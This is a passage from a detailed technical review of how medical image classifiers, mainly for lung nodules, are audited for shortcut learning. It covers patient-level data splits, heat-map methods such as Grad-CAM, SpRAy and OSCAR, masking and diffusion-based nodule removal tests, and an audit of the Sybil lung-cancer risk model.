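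The patient-split networks had a validation problem too. Ashames and colleagues drew new validation patients at every epoch, so a patient who served for validation in one epoch could have served for training in the one before. If a fifth of the patients were in the validation set each time, the chance that a given patient had stayed out of training for the first five epochs would be

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%.

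The test patients stayed separate, so this doesn't inflate the patient-split test scores. But the paper presents a steadily rising validation curve as a sign that the network wasn't overfitting, and a network memorising patients could produce the same curve.

The networks had a hard task and little data. The researchers shrank whole slices to the networks' usual input size, so a small nodule covered only a few pixels. Baltatzis and colleagues instead gave their networks patches 32 mm wide around the nodule. This difference may be why a diameter threshold scored 83% to 85% in their study, while the patient-split networks scored 64% to 74% on nodules with clearer ratings.

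### Heat maps of four patients

Ashames and colleagues used a method similar to Grad-CAM to draw heat maps for eight randomly chosen test images. They report scores for six of these images, which come from four patients. The table shows the mean heat inside the nodule, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the pixel correlation between the heat map and the nodule's outline.

| Patient | Mean heat, image-level split | Mean heat, patient-level split | Correlation, image-level split | Correlation, patient-level split |
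|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.013 | 0.062 |
| 37 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.031 | 0.076 |
| 47, image a | 0 | 0.81 | 0.011 | 0.056 |
| 47, image b | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 240, image a | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.005 | 0.033 |
| 240, image b | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.023 | 0.067 |

In all six images, the nodule was hotter on the heat map from the network trained with the patient-level split. The maximum heat inside the nodule followed the same pattern. The researchers also show a malignant nodule from another patient's scan. Both networks classified it correctly, but only the patient-split network's map showed heat around the nodule. The researchers conclude that a classifier is interpretable only if its developers split the data by patient.

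The correlations give this conclusion little support. All are below 0.08, and the order reverses in one image. Coarse maps of small nodules score low even when they highlight the right place, so these values don't show that the maps failed. But they are too small to show that either network focused on the nodule. The mean heat looks more impressive, but it doesn't penalise heat outside the nodule.

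Four patients are very few, too. If the split made no difference and each patient were equally likely to favour either network, all four would still point the same way with probability

2 × 0.5⁴ = 12.5%.

Even with a thousand patients, we could conclude only that these particular networks differ. Arun and colleagues found that retraining the same design from a new starting point can change its heat maps considerably, so we would need to train several networks on each split to attribute the difference to the split.

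The choice of images is a further problem, because they came from the test set and the image-split network had probably trained on other slices of the same patients. It could recognise those patients by their ribs or spine, without using the nodule. The patient-split network could not do this if the patients were new to it. The maps may therefore show how a network behaves with familiar patients, rather than what it looks for in a new one. Images from the 16 further patients would have been new to both networks. Ashames and colleagues call the heat-map images "challenge images" in one place in their 2023 preprint, which would mean the images came from those 16 patients, but they describe them as test images elsewhere in the preprint and in the published version.

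The two zeros are also ambiguous. If the software removed negative values, as Grad-CAM does, those nodules may have counted against the class.

It is still reasonable to hypothesise that the patient-split networks focus better on the nodule, since training does less to make a network learn about nodules if it can lower its loss by memorising patients. But the patient-split networks could also memorise their training patients, because each patient supplied many similar slices. Splitting by patient only stops that memorisation from raising the test score.

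### A study that would settle it

LIDC-IDRI has enough patients for a much stronger test. Nazarov and colleagues had 870 patients with rated nodules and put 134 of them in the test set. Radiologists' ratings are good enough here because the question is which parts of the scan the network relies on, not whether it detects cancer.

1. **Fix the test patients first.** Set aside one group that neither network will train on. Choose a second group whose other slices go only to the image-split network. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of familiar patients from a general difference in focus.
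2. **Change only the patient overlap.** Give both networks the same number of training images, the same mix of classes and the same fixed validation patients. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* includes an experiment of this kind, which keeps the test images fixed and varies which patients supply the training images.
3. **Train each version several times.** Ten random starts per split would show whether the difference between splits is larger than the difference between runs.
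4. **Report the AUROC, sensitivity and specificity.** Compare them with a constant answer and a diameter threshold.
5. **Score the heat maps of all test images.** Average the scores within each patient first, so that a large nodule with many slices doesn't dominate. Crop the scans or use a finer grid, so that a correct map can get a high score.
6. **Add controls for the heat maps.** Draw the same maps for networks with random weights, and score an average nodule outline as if it were a map.

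The confidence intervals for the AUROC should come from resampling patients. Narayanan (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment*, did this for two classifiers on LIDC-IDRI. Narayanan drew patients at random with replacement, kept all of each patient's annotations, recalculated the AUROC, and repeated this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval.

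With 112 test patients, the classifiers' AUROCs differed by 0.005, with an interval from −0.087 to 0.090. Such intervals narrow roughly with the square root of the number of patients, so halving this one would take about 450 test patients, which cross-validation could provide. With 16 patients, the interval would run from about −0.23 to 0.23.

In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) used a further control, drawing a box around the hot area of each map and then moving the box without changing its size. If the moved box overlaps the disease as much as the original does, the map's position adds no information. On one chest X-ray collection, CAM and Grad-CAM beat the moved boxes for only two to four of seven findings. Radiologists beat them for four to seven, so the test can be passed. For nodules, the moved boxes should stay inside the lungs, since a box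 over the spine would be too easy to beat.

The claim of better focus would be well supported if the patient-split maps beat both the controls and the image-split maps on patients neither network had trained on, and did so in most training runs. If the advantage appeared only for patients the image-split network had trained on, it would instead be evidence that this network recognised them.

A newer collection could show whether the result holds outside LIDC-IDRI, whose scans come largely from routine care. *LUCQUE* (Topalis, Lemaréchal and colleagues, 2026) describes scans of 1,678 people from a screening programme in Québec, with 1,776 outlined nodules. Researchers send their model to the collection's platform and get back only summary results, so nobody can train on the test scans.

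The median nodule there has a volume of 89 mm³, the volume of a sphere about 5.5 mm across. It would be only three or four pixels wide on a whole slice shrunk to 224 pixels across, so cropping would be essential. Only 53 of the scans fall into the two most suspicious screening categories, so there are few probable cancers for comparing the networks.

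## Whether a heat map reveals a shortcut

Even a perfectly faithful heat map cannot show whether the reason for a diagnosis is sound, because a shortcut can lie within the nodule's outline and other parts of the chest can contain real signs of cancer. Ashames and colleagues nevertheless took heat on the nodule as a sign of a trustworthy classifier.

### Four combinations

| | Sound reason | Unsound reason |
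|---|---|---|
| Heat on the nodule | Spiky edge, size, calcium | Measuring marks, scanner noise, the nodule's position |
| Heat elsewhere | Emphysema, enlarged lymph nodes | Chest drain, text marker, edge of the frame |

A faithful and fine enough map tells the auditor which row a case belongs to. The auditor wants to know the column.

A heat map can easily highlight the lesion even when the classifier relies on a shortcut. The crosses that sonographers use to measure a lump sit at its edges, so heat on them traces its outline. Scanner noise is present in a nodule's pixels as well as in the rest of the image. A less obvious shortcut is position. If most malignant nodules in the training set lie in one part of the chest, a network can use the surrounding anatomy to infer where a nodule is. Each value in the last feature maps covers a wide patch of the image, so the heat may still be centred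 on the nodule.

Heat away from the nodule may be legitimate if the classifier predicts whether the patient has cancer. It may fall on emphysema or on enlarged lymph nodes in the chest, which can mean that a cancer has spread but can also be caused by infection. These signs are less useful for deciding which of a patient's nodules is malignant. Emphysema, for example, raises the risk for all of them.

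*Refining Focus in AI for Lung Cancer* (Tushar, 2024) compares two classifiers trained on the same hospital's screening scans. One received a block of tissue about 45 mm wide around each nodule, and the other received the full width of the chest. The table gives their AUROCs.

| Test set | Block around the nodule | Full width of the chest |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| LUNA16 (external) | 0.90 | 0.63 |
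| National Lung Screening Trial (external) | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The chest-wide classifier's heat maps were diffuse and often highlighted areas outside the nodule. It also did worse than the other classifier on all three test sets, though it would probably have done better if it had been making good use of emphysema or lymph nodes. The highlighting outside the nodule therefore looks more like a failure to focus on the nodule than use of extra medical evidence.

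The comparison doesn't show whether context can help, though. At the stated resolution, the chest-wide classifier received a slab only 10 mm thick, and the two classifiers were pretrained differently. All 969 patients in the screening-trial test had cancer, so the classifiers had to pick out the malignant nodules, and emphysema is little help with that.

The neat maps of the nodule classifier are weak evidence too. The nodule was always at the centre of its block, so a map with a fixed hot spot in the middle would have looked just as good. Tushar judged the maps by eye and didn't score them against that baseline.

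### A shortcut that heat maps helped to expose

Heat maps have revealed some shortcuts, such as the text markers in the COVID-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues. A prostate cancer study did more to check what the maps suggested.

Doctors need to know whether prostate cancer has reached a patient's lymph nodes. A PET scan with a tracer that binds to prostate cancer cells shows this fairly well but is expensive, so Hartenstein, Lübbe and colleagues (2020), in *Prostate Cancer Nodal Staging*, tried to predict the PET result from CT alone. They outlined 2,616 lymph nodes in 549 patients, 431 of them positive on PET. The network received a 48 mm square slice centred on one node, and the researchers trained the same design in three ways:

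- **Status-balanced:** equal numbers of positive and negative nodes.
- **Location-balanced:** equal numbers of positive and negative nodes within each region of the body.
- **Masked:** the status-balanced nodes, with every pixel outside the node set to zero.

In the status-balanced set, 91% of the nodes in the groin were negative, while 94% of those at the back of the abdomen were positive. On images of groin nodes, this network's heat maps often highlighted the border between skin and air, not the node. The researchers concluded that the network had learned to recognise the groin and use it as evidence against cancer.

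They also trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many simple decision trees, using only each node's volume and body region. The table gives the AUROC on 130 test nodes.

| Training set | Network | Volume and region only |
|---|---|---|
| Status-balanced | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Location-balanced | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Masked | 0.86 | Not tested |

A program that never saw the image scored 0.90, so knowing the region helped a lot on this test. Balancing the regions removed most of that advantage. The location-balanced network still scored 0.86, well above the 0.65 for volume and region, so it had probably learned something from the nodes themselves. Two radiologists averaged 0.81.

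Hartenstein and colleagues call their best network "most likely essentially useless" on data without the same regional pattern. That may be too harsh, since the network also classified some groin nodes as positive. Prostate cancer does spread to some regions more than others, so a node's region is partly real medical evidence. But the exact percentages also depended on which nodes the researchers chose to outline, and they tended to pick large, clearly visible ones, many of them in the groin.

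The results also have two weaknesses. The location-balanced set had 548 nodes instead of 732, which may explain part of the drop. The paper also describes setting aside individual nodes for the test rather than whole patients. With almost five nodes per patient, many patients probably had nodes in both the training and test sets.

The researchers used the heat maps to decide which cue to examine, but could test it only because they had recorded each node's region. The other two networks' maps were much less informative and looked similar whether the network was right or wrong. The masked network's maps often showed a halo of heat outside the node, where every pixel was zero. The researchers think the halo may reflect the node's size. This network was given only the node, so it would have been wrong to treat heat outside the node as proof of a shortcut.

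### Planting a false clue

With real shortcuts, nobody knows for certain what the network used. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting the shortcut themselves. They trained networks to estimate age group from hand X-rays, grade arthritis on knee X-rays and recognise ten dog breeds. In each task, the shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, which they added to the training images of one class only.

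The test for reliance on a clue was to add it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. A network counted as reliant if more than 85% of these images switched to the clue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three clues.

They then drew maps with input gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, and compared the maps using the SSIM (higher means more similar). The table gives the range of SSIM values across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

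| Maps compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant network on an image with the clue, and an ideal map of the clue alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Normal network on an image with the clue, and the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | Not reported |
| Reliant and normal networks on an image without the clue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |

The top row describes a user who already suspects the clue and chooses images that contain it. The maps match a visible tag fairly well but barely match the blur, even though the user knows what to look for.

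The middle row measures false alarms, where a heat map highlights the tag although the network did not use it. These maps looked almost as convincing as the maps from networks that relied on the tag. In the dog task, input gradients matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the reliant one (0.71). A bright tag on a heat map is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the tag.

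The bottom row describes a user who doesn't know about the clue and happens to look at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user, but their numbers are less clear. For the tag, three of the four methods gave similarities between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale, so the maps did differ. But Arun and colleagues found that maps can change just as much when a developer retrains the same design, so a user couldn't attribute the difference to a shortcut. None of the measures compares two normal networks, which would show how much difference to expect from retraining alone.

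The study also tested TCAV, a method in which the user supplies example images of a concept, such as "hospital tag", and the software estimates how strongly the class score depends on it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. The scores for ordinary anatomical concepts did not indicate a problem. TCAV seemed less prone to false alarms than the heat maps.

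Finally, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The table gives the median rating for the reliant classifier, so a lower number is better.

| Explanation | Not told about possible clues | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Heat maps made people doubt the classifier more but didn't lead them to reject it, even when they knew what kind of problem to expect. Only about half of the participants had ever trained a model, and none judged medical images in this test.

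### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to these similarity measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They created artificial heat maps for pictures of simple shapes and scored them in the same way. Perfect maps of a planted stripe scored 1.000, and maps of random noise scored 0.965. A high similarity score can therefore mean very little, although the exact figures may not carry over to X-rays.

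Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a second classifier:

1. Train 100 networks on data with a planted clue and 100 on clean data.
2. Draw heat maps from 70 networks of each kind, and train the second classifier to tell from a map which kind of network it came from.
3. Test it on maps from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the score, and 0.5 is guessing.

The table gives the results for heat maps on the simple shapes.

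| Planted clue | All images | Clue's class, clue absent | Other classes, clue absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The maps contained traces of the shortcut even when the clue was absent, especially for images from the affected class. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that heat maps hold useful information that people often can't see.

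This is consistent with the finding that people miss unknown clues, because the second classifier learned the effects of one particular clue from 140 labelled networks. A developer with a single suspect classifier lacks such a collection, and would need to know the clue to produce one. But the result is a reason to compare maps systematically instead of looking at them one by one.

### Grouping maps to find a pattern

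Looking at more maps helps when a clue is rare. If 2% of images contain it, the chance that it appears in at least one of ten randomly chosen images is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

For a 95% chance, the auditor needs 149 images. The map also has to highlight the clue, and the auditor has to notice it.

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, reduces this work. It computes an LRP map for every image, shrinks the maps and groups similar ones. A person then inspects each group, without having to name a clue in advance. The best-known shortcut of the kind it can find is a watermark that appeared on about 20% of the horse training images in one public collection.

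Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that SpRAy groups maps by the location of the heat, not by the feature the heat covers. A watermark that appears in different corners of different images would therefore probably produce several groups, as would a marker on an X-ray or a chest drain that enters from either side.

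One method uses a second program to outline named parts of each image, then averages the heat within each part over all images. In a test with watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs, the watermark had an average heat of 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. For a chest X-ray, the parts could be the lungs, the heart, tubes and text. The method finds a clue only if the outlining program can recognise it, so it would miss blur and scanner noise.

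### Comparing the classifier with two others

OSCAR, a method from December 2025, tests whether a classifier uses the same regions as a network trained to recognise a suspected attribute, such as sex. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, describe these steps:

1. Take the classifier under audit (T). Train a second network (B) for the same diagnosis on data in which the attribute is balanced, and a third (A) to predict the attribute.
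2. Draw a heat map from each network for every test image.
3. Divide the images into regions, and rank the regions of each map from hottest to coldest.
4. Take each region's median rank over all images, which gives one list of ranks per network.
5. Calculate how well the lists of T and A agree after allowing for B.

The last step uses a partial correlation. If r_TA is the ordinary correlation between the lists of T and A, and so on,

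partial correlation = (r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)].

Suppose r_TA is 0.5 and r_AB is 0.55. If r_TB is 0.9, the partial correlation is 0.01, because the balanced network accounts for nearly all the agreement between T and A. If r_TB is 0.2, the partial correlation is 0.48, so T and A share a pattern that the diagnosis doesn't explain. The software can also show how much each region contributes to the result.

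The researchers tested OSCAR on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain MRI. For the X-rays, they trained the audited classifier on 10,000 images in which 99.5% of the women and 0.5% of the men had fluid around the lung. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. For brain MRI, it was 0.89 for an Alzheimer's disease classifier trained with a similar imbalance between the sexes.

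As the researchers made the X-ray training data more balanced, the partial correlation fell towards zero and accuracy in the worst-served group rose. The features still predicted sex almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.92 at the strongest imbalance and 0.91 with balanced data for one of the designs. OSCAR therefore tracked the classifiers' use of sex more closely than the AUROC did.

The p-values are probably too small, because the significance tests shuffle the regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions have similar heat. For an image of this size, the standard Grad-CAM grid of the ResNet used here has 49 values, fewer than the number of regions in any of the X-ray tests. The similarity between neighbouring regions affects the p-values more than the correlations.

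OSCAR also needs images that line up with one another and a record of the attribute for the training images. A developer with that record can already compare error rates between groups, and a difference in those rates is a more direct sign of harm. OSCAR additionally indicates where in the image the shortcut lies. On the X-rays, the contributing regions were spread widely, which Achara and colleagues think may partly reflect the shadow of breast tissue.

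#### Several shortcuts in one dataset

Averaging over a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that appears in only some of the images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) adapts OSCAR to work on each image separately. For every image, the method draws one map of the regions that support agreement with the attribute network and another of those that support agreement with the balanced network. It then sorts the pairs into recurring patterns, eight in the main experiments, and an image can belong partly to several.

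The researchers tried the method on five datasets with deliberately unbalanced training data. On chest X-rays, the shortcut patterns lay around the breast shadow or below the lungs, while the patterns shared with the balanced network lay on the lungs. On skin photographs, where the suspected attribute was the collection that an image came from, some shortcut patterns overlapped the lesion, so an auditor who treated any heat on the lesion as legitimate could have missed them.

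To test whether the patterns also help find mistakes, the researchers measured each pattern's error rate on half of the test images, then used these rates to choose the riskiest 20% of the other half. Choosing at random would find 20% of the errors. The table compares the patterns with two simpler scores on the medical datasets, for a vision transformer (ViT) and a ResNet.

| Images and attribute | Network | Eight patterns | Low agreement with the balanced network | High agreement with the attribute network |
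|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | ViT | 57.1% | 60.8% | 27.8% |
| Chest X-rays, sex | ResNet | 40.2% | 43.0% | 25.1% |
| Tissue slides, hospital | ViT | 43.4% | 55.3% | 17.1% |
| Tissue slides, hospital | ResNet | 46.2% | 53.6% | 19.7% |
| Skin, source collection | ViT | 40.2% | 44.2% | 20.7% |
| Skin, source collection | ResNet | 31.5% | 34.5% | 18.8% |

Choosing images by these patterns found far more errors than chance, but choosing the images with the lowest agreement with the balanced network worked better in all six rows, and in nine of ten tests overall. A variant of the patterns that also uses regions of disagreement did slightly better than the agreement score in nine of ten tests. The grouping is therefore more useful for showing what kinds of shortcut there might be than for finding errors.

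Agreement with the attribute network was about as good as chance at detecting errors on the tissue and skin test sets. The balance of these sets helps explain the result. A classifier that uses a shortcut is right whenever the clue happens to match the diagnosis, which is half the time on a balanced set.

The simple score may also succeed for reasons that have little to do with shortcuts. Each map explains its own network's prediction, so when the audited classifier is wrong and the balanced one is right, their maps explain opposite answers and will tend to differ. An auditor could test this by flagging the images on which the two networks disagree and counting how many errors this finds.

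A bright area on these maps may be one that neither network used much, because a region can score highly when both networks ranked it unexpectedly high or when both ranked it unexpectedly low. Retraining changed which images the method selected. Two versions shared between 26% and 53% of their selected images, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

### What an auditor can infer

**From one map.** Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a classifier relies on a hospital tag, and a heat map then highlights the tag. If such maps appear for 80% of classifiers that use the tag and 60% of those that don't, the chance rises only to

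0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%.

It would rise to 89% with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The auditor can estimate both rates by training copies of the classifier with and without a planted tag. Drawing more maps from the same classifier would not replace this test, because a method that wrongly highlights a tag in one image is likely to do so in others.

A pattern that recurs across many patients' heat maps is a good reason to investigate, particularly if it lies in an area with no medical meaning. Finding no pattern doesn't rule out a shortcut, because scanner noise and blur may not produce a distinct hot spot, and a marker whose position varies between images may disappear when the maps are averaged.

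An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a particular clue can choose images that contain it and draw heat maps for the class the clue favours. The same maps from a network trained on balanced data show how much heat falls on the clue when the network has little reason to use it. If the audited classifier puts clearly more heat there, and still does after retraining, it probably relies on the clue. Editing the clue out of the images and checking whether the output changes is a stronger test. This may be the only useful test for a clue inside the nodule, such as scanner noise.

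## Removing, masking or inserting the nodule

Changing part of an image and running the classifier again measures that part's influence directly, whereas a heat map only estimates it. If the classifier relies on a nodule, its score should change when the nodule is removed. If the score stays the same, either the classifier did not use the nodule or something else in the scan was enough to produce that score.

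Occlusion maps use the same idea, but they slide a square over the whole image regardless of what it covers. A removal test starts from an outline of the lesion, the organ or a suspected clue. The hard part is deciding what to fill the outlined area with.

### Hiding the lungs

In *Mask of truth* (2024, journal version 2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues made five versions of each of 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection: the full image, one with the lungs blacked out along their outline, one with a rectangle containing the lungs blacked out, and two with everything except the lungs or the rectangle blacked out. They trained separate networks on each version to detect five findings, then tested every network on all five versions.

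For fluid around the lung, the networks trained on full images had an AUROC of 0.91 with the whole rectangle visible, 0.86 with the lungs hidden, and 0.47 with only the lungs visible.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fluid lies around the lung and some of it may fall outside the lung outline. The black area also has the shape of the lungs, which disease can change. Blacking out a rectangle instead hides that shape. Networks trained and tested on these images still had AUROCs of at least 0.85 for fluid and 0.74 for pneumonia, which is harder to explain medically. However, the rectangle's size still varies between patients. And because these networks were trained without the lungs, their scores show that the rest of the image contains useful clues but don't show that an ordinary classifier uses them.

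A radiology resident with five years of experience looked at a sample of the same images and found only 2 of 35 cases of disease in the versions without lungs. One of the two was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. The networks were therefore probably using something that doctors don't look for, although one reader and 35 cases are too few to establish this firmly.

On X-rays from the NIH collection, networks trained on images without the lungs had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.63, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for networks trained on full images. Their low scores would be expected if the clues were specific to PadChest, but the NIH test used full images, which networks trained on masked images had never seen. Networks trained on the lungs alone also did badly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60.

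#### When the mask gives away the answer

Sourget and colleagues ran the same experiment on 1,345 photographs of the retina, some showing glaucoma. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by comparing the size of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, with the size of the cup, the hollow in the disc's centre. Here the researchers trained and tested each network on the same version of the photographs.

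| Visible part | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full image | 0.68 |
| Disc only | 0.78 |
| Rectangle around the disc only | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

The networks relied on the disc, as they should. Then the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only, and the AUROC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. The network was evidently sensitive to the size of the visible area, although the ring of surrounding tissue shown in the enlarged area may also have contributed. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, so a network can pass the masking test by relying on the right structure without detecting signs of disease in it.

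### Why a black patch misleads

Like the grey squares of occlusion maps, a black patch can change the output by itself. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give an example from brain MRI in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Their network correctly detected a tumour in the full image. When they blacked out other parts of the image, the output changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Someone who treated this as a removal test would conclude that the network relied on the healthy tissue.

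Researchers call this missingness bias. The usual measure compares how often the classifier chooses each class before and after random masking. If p_c is the share of images assigned to class c before masking and q_c is the share afterwards,

D = Σ_c q_c ln(q_c / p_c).

Suppose a classifier calls half of the full images healthy and 80% of the masked ones. Then

D = 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19.

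A value of zero means the overall shares didn't change. But random masking also hides some tumours, and "healthy" may be a reasonable answer for those images. The measure therefore reflects both the distortion and a real loss of evidence.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the distortion without retraining the network. They fit a simple formula that adjusts the class scores of masked images to match the network's predictions for the full images. This makes heat maps based on masking more reliable, but it would be risky in a removal test. The formula is fitted to restore the original prediction even when the mask has hidden the tumour, so it could erase the change that the test is supposed to detect.

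*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) points out that a convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so any removed region has to be filled with something. With a vision transformer, the developer can avoid this by leaving patches out entirely. Sridhar's network was a transformer, but it received black patches, so the removed regions were still filled.

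### Filling the gap with healthy tissue

A more realistic option is to replace the lesion with the tissue that might have been there without it. Most recent methods do this with a diffusion model. During training, the developer adds random noise to real images in many small steps, and a network learns to remove it. The trained network can then generate a new image from noise, or rebuild part of an existing image to fit its surroundings. The edited scan is a counterfactual image, a copy of the original that differs in one respect.

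The editing model can also learn shortcuts. In its training images, a collapsed lung often appears together with a chest drain, so when asked to remove the collapse, it may remove the drain as well. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) prevents this with two outlines, one around the area that must change and one around the area that must not. The model can still make small changes to the rest of the image, which avoids visible seams at the edge of the edit.

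With this tool, they removed the collapsed lung from an X-ray but kept the drain, and the classifier still labeled the X-ray as showing a collapsed lung. In another example, they removed the signs of COVID-19 but kept the marks that distinguished the hospitals, and the classifier still labeled the image as COVID-19. These edits separate the clue from the disease more cleanly than comparing different patients does.

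Editing has improved since then. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), readers who didn't know which program had made each image judged 93.3% of a new editor's 240 edits to be valid, compared with 82.1% for RadEdit. The paper reports separate results for six conditions, but nodules aren't one of them.

### Sybil and its training

The most thorough test of this kind for lung nodules is an audit of Sybil, a model that uses one CT scan to estimate a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years. In *Sybil*, Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.92 on held-out scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, 0.86 at a hospital in Boston and 0.94 at one in Taiwan, all for predicting cancer within one year.

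Sybil was trained on about 28,000 scans from the American trial. For people who developed cancer within a year of a scan, two chest radiologists drew boxes around the suspicious lesions. According to *NLST-Sybil* (2025), the radiologists knew where the cancer was later found. They also marked early lesions there that didn't yet look like cancer.

Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, explain how training used the boxes. A 3D convolutional network turns the scan into feature maps, and two branches summarise them. One keeps the largest values, and the other calculates attention weights, which determine how much each part of the scan contributes to its summary. The loss function penalised both wrong predictions and attention that didn't match the boxes or the lung with the cancer.

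Sybil's attention should fall on suspicious lesions, because the developers penalized attention elsewhere during training. This doesn't guarantee that the lesions determine the predicted risk, because the other branch had no such penalty and the final layer can combine the two branches in any way that lowers the loss.

### How the audit edits a scan

Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Sybil*, trained a diffusion model to fill in missing parts of chest CT scans. They cut small blocks from the American trial's scans, hid random blobs covering up to 40% of each block, and had the model restore the hidden parts. Nobody had to mark nodules. Nodules rarely take up more than 0.1% of the lung, so the model nearly always fills a gap with healthy tissue.

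To remove a nodule, the researchers erase everything inside its outline and use the model to fill in the area, leaving the rest of the scan unchanged. To insert a nodule, they copy one from another patient, paste it into the scan, add some noise and use the model to remove the noise. Too little noise leaves a visible paste mark, and too much changes the nodule. They chose a noise level of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

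Two radiologists checked the results. For removal, they looked at 40 blocks of lung, half real healthy tissue and half edited, and tried to tell which was which. They were right 57% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing, and tended to answer "real". For insertion, they compared 110 pairs of original and inserted nodules at 11 noise levels, and a noise level of 0.3 gave the best balance.

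These tests are small. If each of the 40 blocks counts as one result, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the radiologists' true accuracy could be as high as 72%. The insertion test had about ten pairs per noise level. Even if all ten showed no visible flaws, flaws could still be visible in up to 31% of cases.

The researchers also removed each nodule five times with different random starts, and its estimated effect on Sybil hardly changed. When they used four simple fills instead, such as the average brightness of the block, the estimates varied far more. This supports their warning about crude fills, but the comparison isn't quite fair because four different fills will naturally disagree more than five runs of one method. A method can also give consistent estimates that are wrong.

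### How much of the risk comes from the nodules

The audit summarises each scan with a simple formula. If p is Sybil's risk for the original scan and p₀ is its risk after the removal of all known nodules,

share of risk from nodules = (p − p₀) / p.

If the risk is 0.40 with the nodules and 0.16 without them,

(0.40 − 0.16) / 0.40 = 60%.

A share near zero means removing the nodules barely changed the risk, and a negative share means removing them raised it. The share doesn't show how large the risk was, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.008 also gives 60%. An auditor should report the risks before and after removal along with the share.

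#### Separating several nodules

When a scan has several nodules, the researchers run Sybil on every combination of them, as SHAP does with regions of an image. They then describe the results with a formula for the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

log-odds ≈ μ + Σ_i φ_i n_i + Σ_i<j φ_ij n_i n_j.

Here n_i is 1 if nodule i is present and 0 if not, μ is the score without nodules, φ_i is the effect of nodule i, and φ_ij is the extra effect of having both i and j. Suppose the risk is 0.16 without nodules, 0.34 with only nodule A, 0.20 with only nodule B and 0.40 with both. On the log-odds scale, A adds about 1 and B about 0.25. Together they add about 1.25, which is roughly the sum of their separate effects, so φ_AB is close to zero.

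In most scans, the nodules' separate effects reproduced Sybil's scores almost perfectly, and adding terms for pairs of nodules removed nearly all the exceptions. Sobieski and colleagues conclude that Sybil treats nodules as separate units whose effects mostly add up.

That is less surprising than it sounds, because a scan with one nodule gives two scores and the formula has two numbers to fit, so the fit is perfect whatever scores Sybil gives. With two nodules, the fit is also perfect once the formula includes their pairwise term. LUNA25, the larger of the two collections in the audit, has 6,163 nodules in 4,069 scans, about 1.5 per scan. Testing whether the separate effects add up requires scans with at least two nodules, and testing the full formula requires at least three. The audit would be more convincing if it reported the fit for those scans alone.

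### What drove Sybil's risk

In many LUNA25 scans with confirmed cancer, the nodules' share of the predicted risk was close to zero. The shares formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher. In the second collection, which had 243 scans and more severe disease, Sybil's predicted risk depended more on the nodules. The table shows individual cases from the audit.

| Case | What the researchers removed | Share of risk |
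|---|---|---|
| Benign, wrongly flagged | Five nodules, one large and dense | 60% |
| Benign, wrongly flagged | Nodules, mainly one with a dense centre and hazy edge | 78% |
| Malignant, missed | Two nodules near the edge of the lung | 11% |
| Malignant, correctly flagged | The nodules | About 0 |
| Benign | Two ECG electrodes on the skin | 50% |

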